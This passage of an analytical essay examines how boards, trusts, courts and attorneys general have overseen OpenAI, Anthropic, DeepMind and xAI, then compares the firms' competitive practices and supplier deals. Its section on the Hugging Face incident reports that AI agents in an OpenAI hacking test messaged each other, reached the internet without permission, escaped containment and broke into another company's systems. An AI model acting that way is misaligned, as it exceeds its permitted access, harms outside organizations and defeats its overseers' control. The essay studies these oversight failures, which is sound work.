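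On that account, the episode did not test whether a board could put safety before profit, but trust and safety are hard to separate here. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Part-time directors get most of their information from managers, so if they cannot trust the chief executive, they cannot judge whether a model is safe.

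Some former directors repeated their criticisms in court in 2026, faulting Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that on one day of the trial, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The testimony shows that the directors still held their view, but it does not settle who was right, because Musk's side was trying to prove the same claim.

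OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave its directors unusual freedom because investors could not vote them out. Directors of Microsoft or Amazon who dismissed a successful chief executive against investors' wishes could expect to lose their seats at the next annual meeting. Protection from investors was of little use to OpenAI's board, however, once the staff could take their skills to another company.

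### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

A year later OpenAI's directors and managers agreed on a proposal that would take away most of the directors' power to oversee the company. In December 2024 the company published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and concentrate on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

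Investors had given OpenAI reasons to restructure quickly. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Musk was already suing when Meta, a direct competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024 asking him to block the plan. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and the Not For Private Gain group published its first open letter to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. The coalition that became EyesOnOpenAI was also pressing Bonta to act.

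On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Altman told employees that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general probably had the most influence, because they could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets, and a long lawsuit would have put SoftBank's deadline at risk. The campaigners had no such power, but they gave the officials legal arguments and evidence of public support. The talks were private, so nobody outside them knows how close either official came to suing.

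While they were negotiating the final terms in September 2025, Bonta and Jennings warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They had met the company's lawyers in Delaware earlier that week. OpenAI needed their approval, so it had a strong reason to respond even though the complaint had little to do with share classes. The agreements it signed the following month included commitments on safety and on risks to teenagers.

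Investors also got much of what they wanted. OpenAI removed the caps on their profits, and SoftBank did not withdraw. The attorneys general had preserved the nonprofit's right to appoint the board without making the company less attractive to investors.

OpenAI's founders said in 2019 that they were relying on the nonprofit's directors to protect the mission, but by 2024 those directors wanted to loosen the arrangement. The company's legal form still mattered in this dispute, since state officials could intervene only because a charity owned the company. Bonta and Jennings would have had no comparable say over a similar change at Anthropic, which has never had a nonprofit parent.

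### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's mission and profiting from the change. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. If he had won, the court could have removed Altman permanently, which the board had failed to do in 2023.

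The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Michigan Public, the jury found that he had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and also dismissed Musk's claim against Microsoft for helping OpenAI.

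As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the mission. One of Musk's lawyers promised an appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested it would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The verdict removed an obstacle to any stock market listing by OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional and that he was trying to damage a competitor, since he had started his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before suing. A rival's claim can be true even if his motive is selfish, but that motive makes him an unreliable guardian of the mission, because he may settle or drop a good case when his business interests change.

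The trial could not have settled the wider argument about safety. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers beforehand that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The trial's most useful result for outsiders was sworn testimony about how OpenAI's overseers had behaved.

### The committee's requests for delay

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a group of employees assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can then intervene. The committee became independent of management in September 2024, when Zico Kolter became its chair (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman had sat on an earlier version of the committee.

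The committee had four members in late 2025, when Kolter said in an interview published in Fortune (2025) that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. He would not say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter was more forthcoming as a witness on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused a delay. He said managers had not resisted.

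This is the clearest known case of overseers at a mission-governed developer using their power over a product and prevailing. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he had no job at the company to protect. His testimony supported OpenAI's defense against a claim that it had abandoned its mission, but he gave it under oath and Musk's lawyers could question him.

Kolter did not identify the delayed models, the dates or the reasons, and nobody else has published them. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much the delays constrained OpenAI. A three-day wait for a missing test result would have made almost no difference, but a six-week wait while a competitor released a better model could have lost the company many customers. The managers' cooperation is also hard to interpret. They may have accepted the committee's authority even when complying hurt OpenAI, or the committee may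 have asked only for things they were willing to do anyway.

It is also unclear whether the restructuring agreements caused the delays. In 2024, the committee already had authority to delay releases, and the attorneys general only later wrote its powers into a binding document. The two requests could have come before or after that document.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

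In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

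Staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on June 27, the employees on call decided the test could continue. The table lists the main events and what is publicly known about the committee's part in each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known role of the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | None |
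| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue | None |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity causes an outage; staff make repairs and resume testing | None |
| July 8–13 | Agents escape again and attack Hugging Face | None |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its responsibility | None |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | Oversees the review and receives regular briefings on new controls |

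The last row comes from OpenAI (2026), which announced the committee's role in its first public statement about the incident. A week later, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee. So the committee's documented involvement began only after the attack was over. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee's members about the earlier escapes.

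The committee's four part-time directors probably did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings published on August 26, that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The people in charge of fixing the July outage did not understand what the team in May had seen. If the news had not reached them, it is unlikely to have reached the directors. The summary does not mention the committee.

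The committee is best known for its power to delay launches, which would not have helped because the model that led the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. However, the committee's responsibilities also cover safety practices during development, so its members could have asked months earlier how the company monitored dangerous tests and who was allowed to stop them. Only internal records could show which of three failures occurred: managers failed to report a serious problem to the committee, its members did not ask about safety practices during development, or they asked and accepted a poor answer.

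OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". In its summary, the company does not say whether the committee will have any part in those decisions. It also paused some of its training, but has not said whether the committee asked for this.

State officials responded more visibly. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by a group of attorneys general in August 2026, demanded that the company preserve its records, including those on the oversight of its tests and on requests for more safeguards. CyberScoop reported that 15 states had written to OpenAI and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). These inquiries may eventually reveal what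 the committee knew.

The OpenAI Foundation strengthened the committee in September by adding Paul Christiano, who has worked for the US government on testing advanced models. In announcing his appointment, the Foundation said the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". That description would clearly include internal tests.

The incident is only weak evidence that OpenAI's structure is worse than its competitors'. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organizations' systems, after staff accidentally ran them without proper isolation. It considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But all three companies made the same general kind of mistake, even though Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI is under a nonprofit and Meta is controlled by its founder.

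### DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never said publicly who was on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, informed the staff that spring.

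DeepMind's leaders had no formal power to overrule Google, which owned all the shares and funded the company's losses. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. The researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but there is no public sign that they organized to do so. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

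DeepMind's leaders wanted the constraint, but its owner refused it. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, created the Trust while they still controlled the company and before most of its investors had arrived. It is much easier to write such a body into a company's documents at the start than to persuade an owner to give up power later. We can't tell from the failed talks whether an independent DeepMind would have behaved more cautiously, since it would still have needed a funder.

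xAI dropped a constraint that it already had. Musk founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, without announcing it. At the time, Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still before a court.

There was no confrontation at xAI because no independent body had the power to object. The people who control a company's votes can remove its public benefit purpose unless someone else must agree. Delaware lets a public benefit corporation give up that status by an ordinary majority vote unless its charter requires more. The Foundation could stop such a change at OpenAI, and the Trust's four directors could stop one at Anthropic if they voted together.

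### The silence of Anthropic's trustees

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause work on dangerous models. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for testing models and adding safeguards as the models become more dangerous. One might have expected the trustees to comment on the change, because the company was loosening a safety rule in response to competition.

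The trustees are not known to have publicly opposed the change or any other decision by Anthropic's managers. The first version of the policy, from 2023, required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes. If that rule still applied, the trustees heard about this change in advance and had a chance to object privately.

The trustees may have agreed with the revision. A trustee could reasonably think that a pause by Anthropic alone would leave customers with a less careful supplier and make nobody safer. The trustees may also have objected and won changes that outsiders never noticed. Or they may have lost and decided that a public dispute would do more harm than good. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors in the same month, so it may not yet have had the board votes to block the revision.

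Another possibility is that managers bring the trustees few hard decisions to disagree about. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires the company to refer the release of a powerful but dangerous model to the board.

Until May 2026, the public had no evidence that OpenAI's committee had ever delayed anything, so critics could have wrongly concluded that it did nothing. Kolter then revealed that it had made two formal requests, but only because Musk had sued. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath, so they could have made several similar requests or none.

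Outsiders also can't learn much from trustees' departures. A trustee who resigned and explained why would provide strong evidence of a dispute, but people also leave for ordinary reasons. Christiano, for example, left the Trust in 2024 to take a government job. If the trustees used their commentary in the annual public benefit report to explain whether they supported the policy change and why, outsiders could begin to tell whether the trustees agreed with it or were too weak to stop it.

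### Who had the decisive power

The winners of the largest disputes could withhold something the other side badly needed. OpenAI's employees could withhold their work in 2023, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings their consent to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and Google its funding for DeepMind. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman, but Microsoft offered him another job within three days.

Staff, investors and public officials therefore seem to have had more influence than boards in disputes over a company's leadership or ownership. These groups have no common interest in restraint. Employees who own shares may defend a leader who promises growth, as they arguably did in 2023, while other employees might strike over a dangerous product. Attorneys general answer to voters, and their priorities can change after an election.

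The committee's requests for delay suggest that overseers are more likely to succeed when they ask for less. A delay means some lost time and perhaps some lost sales for managers, but it does not threaten their careers or the company's existence. Routine requests may also give directors authority they can use later. But the Hugging Face incident shows that managers can fully respect a narrow power while the serious danger develops in an area nobody has asked the committee to examine.

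These findings rest on very few cases, most of them from OpenAI, and the same people appear in several. For example, the new directors who backed the 2024 plan got their seats because of the failed dismissal, so the two episodes are not independent. The better-documented disputes are also likely to be the ones that went badly, because people who settle an argument quietly have little reason to publicize it. Boards may have stopped many risky projects, or given in to managers many times, without outsiders hearing about it.

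Speaking of AI companies in general, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. The difficulty is greatest for decisions about customers and politics. In the known confrontations, overseers never challenged a price, an exclusive contract or a lobbying campaign. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Confirmation that it did would be the first evidence that OpenAI's overseers had examined the choice of a major customer.

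## How the companies have pursued market share

There is no known boardroom dispute over prices or contracts at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best evidence of whether their missions limit their growth is how they treat customers and rivals. Both have used some of the practices that made the platform firms dominant. They differ most on advertising, which OpenAI has adopted and Anthropic has promised to avoid.

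### Revenue, users and business customers

Anthropic now takes in more money than OpenAI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. The number comes from unaudited accounts in the amended prospectus and is slightly above the early figure of $16.8 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's for the same quarter, which implies that OpenAI took in about $10 billion.

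OpenAI is not publicly traded, so most of its figures come from leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Annualized revenue projects a short period's sales over a full year, so $4.2 billion in one month becomes about $50 billion. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

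| Company | Revenue | Use of its AI products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | More than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users, of whom about 100 million pay |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | More than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year |
| Alphabet | $403 billion in 2025 | More than 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app |
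| Meta | $201 billion in 2025 | About 1 billion monthly users of Meta AI (May 2025) |
| Microsoft | $282 billion in the year to June 2025 | 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats (January 2026) |
| Amazon | $717 billion in 2025 | Mostly business customers of its cloud division, which had sales of $129 billion in 2025 |

The platform firms' revenue covers everything they sell, including advertising, software and groceries, so it shows how much money they could put into an AI product, not how well the product sells. The companies report the user counts themselves, and counting monthly rather than weekly users makes a product look more popular.

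Anthropic depends on business customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that customers spending at least $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue over the previous twelve months, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers of that size can bargain. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

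Some widely quoted figures come from investors. Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on large language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The ranking fits the later accounts, but Menlo benefits if people believe it. Valuations call for similar caution. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

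### Selling below cost

A company with rich backers can sell at a loss until its rivals give up, and then raise prices. American courts are skeptical of claims that a company has done this. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff must show that prices were below an appropriate measure of cost and that the company had a realistic chance of recovering its losses later.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Its revenue was about $10 billion, so it spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar it took in. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January. But these costs include research and the training of future models, so they do not show that OpenAI charges paying customers less than it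 costs to serve them. OpenAI more clearly subsidizes the nine in ten ChatGPT users who pay nothing.

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. Its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, after $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It used to rely on investors far more heavily. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025.

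Anthropic and OpenAI have both been cutting prices. Anthropic estimates that its cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Sacra describes OpenAI's cuts for developers as aggressive. Predatory pricing is profitable only if rivals leave the market, and Google and Meta could sustain low prices longer than OpenAI because they can fund free assistants from advertising profits. The losses look more like the result of an expensive contest for customers than part of a plan to charge monopoly prices soon.

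### Paying to be the default

Google is the best-documented example of a technology company using contracts to protect its market power. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. About half of US searches went through the defaults that the contracts covered.

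These payments are hard for a smaller rival to match. Google gave Apple 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. If a batch of searches earns Google $100, Apple receives $36. A smaller search engine with fewer advertisers might earn only $50 from the same searches, and would have to pay Apple 72% of that to match the $36. The searches also give Google data that improve its results, which attracts more users and advertisers and makes the next contract easier to afford.

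In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive distribution deals for search or for its Gemini assistant. He let the company keep paying for default placement, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search engines. A Google executive had testified that spring that the company was already paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing comparable on the public record. Apple began offering ChatGPT through its Siri assistant in December 2024, reportedly without either company paying the other. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the deal shut out other chatbots. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's models as the basis for a new version of Siri, so the deal gave OpenAI little lasting protection. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can also sell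 competing models. It also sells Claude through consulting firms such as Deloitte, which has made it available to more than 470,000 employees.

A lack of money may explain the absence of such deals better than the companies' missions do. Google's payments in 2021 were more than twice OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The absence would be stronger evidence that mission constrained the companies if either had been able to buy an exclusive default and had declined.

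### Bundling

Platform firms can add an AI assistant to products that people already use. Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer Office subscriptions in January 2025 and raised the US price by $3 a month. Google added Gemini to its business software and raised prices the same month, and Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp. But bundling does not guarantee success. By January 2026, Microsoft had sold the full business version of Copilot for only 15 million of its roughly 450 million business seats, about 3%.

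OpenAI and Anthropic have no decades-old software to tie their models to, but Anthropic does something similar on a smaller scale. Its subscriptions include Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and cost heavy users much less than paying by the task. In January 2026 it blocked outside coding tools from drawing on those subscriptions, so developers who preferred a competing tool could no longer use it at the subscription price. Anthropic said the tools broke its terms and caused technical problems that were hard to diagnose.

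### Advertising in ChatGPT and its absence from Claude

OpenAI started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in February 2026. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, which is not a typical time of year. OpenAI has also hired staff from Meta and cut its advertising prices, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

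OpenAI has a mission-based reason for advertising in ChatGPT. It says that advertising helps keep a free version available, and many of its billion weekly users could not or would not pay. It also says that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. But a company paid by advertisers gains from keeping people in conversation longer and learning what they might buy. Google and Meta built their businesses on that incentive, and since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see.

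Anthropic, by contrast, used a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026 to promise that Claude would stay free of advertising. The promise gives up a source of revenue that a close rival has accepted, but it probably costs Anthropic little so far. OpenAI's $3 billion comes to about $3 a year for each weekly user. If Claude had 100 million weekly users and earned the same from each, it would make $300 million, less than half a percent of the $80 billion in annualized revenue that Sacra estimates for Anthropic in October 2026. The promise also helps to sell subscriptions, as the choice of the Super Bowl suggests. Keeping it after business sales stalled would be a stronger sign of restraint.

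### Contracts that forbid competition

All the main developers worry about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of another company's model and cheaply copies much of its ability. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google has a similar rule for developers who use Gemini. Anthropic's commercial terms are broader, forbidding customers to use its services to build a competing product or service, which includes training a competing model. Meta banned using Llama models' output to improve other language models until it relaxed the rule in 2024.

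There is a reasonable safety argument for such terms, because a less careful company could use distillation to acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. The terms also clearly benefit the seller commercially, and a ban on competing products becomes more restrictive as the seller enters more markets. Anthropic's launch of Claude for Legal, for example, put it in competition with Spellbook, a customer that reviews contracts with AI. Customers have some protection if they can switch suppliers, and Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a *Forbes* report that Sacra cites.

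Enforcing the terms can be expensive. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers every kind of violation, from misuse to building rival products.

### Cutting off rivals

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding software maker Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its models at a few days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI for breaking its terms of use, but promised to keep allowing access for safety tests.

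OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, after Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, another maker of coding software and one of OpenAI's earliest customers. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it would end the contract on November 12, the latest date it allowed, and would not supply future models in the meantime. It argued that Musk's companies had a history of breaking contracts, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it had a greater responsibility to control the use of its upcoming Astra model.

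OpenAI has since reversed the decision. Huxiu reports the change alongside other efforts to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. SpaceX may have offered better assurances. But if OpenAI was right not to trust SpaceX with a more dangerous model, stalled revenue was a poor reason to change its mind.

Meta has gone further in restricting access to its own service. It changed the rules of WhatsApp's business service to bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots after January 15, 2026, while still allowing its own assistant. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the change in December 2025. Meta's rule was potentially more harmful than Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, because a coding company that loses Claude can buy another good model, but no other messaging service has as many users as WhatsApp.

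### Acquisitions

Meta, then called Facebook, bought two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to undo both purchases, but a judge ruled in November 2025 that the agency had not proved Meta was a monopolist. Platform firms have also absorbed AI companies without formally buying them. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Each paid to license the smaller company's technology.

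OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly bought companies whose products or staff complement their own. OpenAI's purchases in 2025 included the hardware company io, for about $6.5 billion, and Statsig, which helps developers test software. That December, Anthropic bought Bun, whose software Claude Code runs on. OpenAI came closest to buying a rival when it agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf. The deal collapsed in July 2025, and Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its leaders.

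Both developers could do more of this. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its stock market listing added about $117 billion.

### Suppliers that are also investors

The companies that sell computing power have become some of the developers' largest investors. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company gets the money back as sales and keeps the shares. If the servers cost $6 billion to provide, it has in effect paid $6 billion for a stake priced at $10 billion. The developer gets computing power long before its revenue could cover the cost.

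Anthropic has such ties with three of the four platform firms. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and, according to Zinner, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Google has agreed to own no more than 14.99% of Anthropic, and Amazon no more than 12%, but each can waive its own limit, and Amazon held 14.6% after the listing. Amazon also made interest-free loans to Anthropic and may recover them by deducting them from what it owes the company.

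Chip suppliers have also helped finance Anthropic. According to Rijo, Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it money at 9% interest to pay the rent. When Anthropic listed its shares, seven technology companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in a separate sale. These deals are hard for outsiders to follow. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides disclosed by name.

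One of Anthropic's largest suppliers is a direct competitor. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops Grok. Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After an initial period that ends in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

OpenAI's ties to its suppliers are just as complicated. Fortune reported that the October 2025 deal ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI has since taken money from other suppliers. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have therefore all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can also earn up to 160 million shares in the chipmaker AMD as it installs AMD's chips and meets other targets.

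Because the suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no votes, any pressure they put on the company would come through their contracts. Google has promised Anthropic up to $10 billion more in financing but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If the Trust's directors wanted to turn away profitable customers, they would have to consider both the lost sales and a possible delay in Google's financing. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, and Zinner cautions that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

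Anthropic's fixed bills create pressure to grow even if its suppliers don't ask it to. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level, it would take in about $68 billion over the same period. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. The company has plenty of cash, so it is in no immediate danger, but these commitments make it hard for its board to choose to stop growing.

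### What the competition authorities found

In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, a portion of revenue, and certain rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, leave other AI companies short of computing power and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

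At that point the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, less than the amount the seven technology companies put into Anthropic in one sale in November 2026. The end of Microsoft's cloud exclusivity eased one of the staff's concerns, but the growth of long fixed contracts has probably worsened another, the cost of switching.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the largest technology companies to AI developers in April 2024. It then examined the same three partnerships as the FTC and decided that it could not investigate any of them as a merger:

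- Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024): Anthropic's UK sales were too small, and the two companies' combined market share was too low.
- Google and Anthropic (November 2024): Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic's policies.
- Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025): Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had never gone on to control it.

These decisions concerned jurisdiction, and a CMA official stressed that the last one was not a clean bill of health. Anthropic's UK sales would no longer be an obstacle to jurisdiction. The threshold is now £100 million a year (about $130 million), and Anthropic would pass it if British customers supplied even 0.4% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

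Later action has mostly concerned the platform firms. Mehta's order covers Gemini, the European Commission has investigated Meta over WhatsApp, and the CMA gave itself power in October 2025 to set special rules for Google's search business, including its AI-generated answers. This pattern is consistent with regulators going first after companies that already control something others need.

### What the missions rule out

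The public benefit purpose on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is too general to settle questions about prices, exclusive contracts or advertising. OpenAI's restructuring agreements do not deal with them either. The nearest thing to a limit is OpenAI's promise in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The promise refers to uses of the technology, though one could also read it as a warning against OpenAI's own dominance. Outsiders would struggle to enforce it.

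OpenAI and Anthropic share a commitment to public benefit, but it has not led them to compete in a distinctive way. Their business models differ from each other at least as much as from those of the platform firms. OpenAI, like Google and Meta, serves a huge free audience and sells advertisers access to it. Anthropic relies on business customers, much as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division do. The two developers are much more alike in their contracts, supplier deals and treatment of rivals, where they also resemble the rest of the industry.

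Both companies can reply that scale pays for safety research and, as Anthropic's founders have long argued, keeps a careful developer at the frontier. That is a good reason to seek revenue, but a weaker one for stopping a customer's coding tool from using a subscription or denying a company access to a model because a rival might buy the company. The safety argument supports the distillation rules better, since copying could give careless developers powerful models.

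So far neither developer seems to have much market power. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after GPT-6.2 met a cool reception. By one measure that Huxiu cites, the model won 5.9% of developers' spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Google's new Neon model is gaining users, Amazon has released an open model, and Chinese companies offer cheap models that customers can adapt and run themselves. Many businesses buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear.

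The cost of computing could change this. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, roughly half due before 2031, and very few newcomers could raise such sums. If some of today's competitors run out of money, the survivors will face less pressure to keep prices low, and customers will find it much harder than they do now to escape contract terms by switching.

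## Business the companies refused or delayed

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, although the government had threatened to blacklist it. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. As far as the public record shows, executives made all these decisions. OpenAI made its decisions while state officials were demanding answers about the Hugging Face incident. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have also dropped customers and held back products, though none of them has a trust, a foundation or a public benefit purpose in its charter.

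### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

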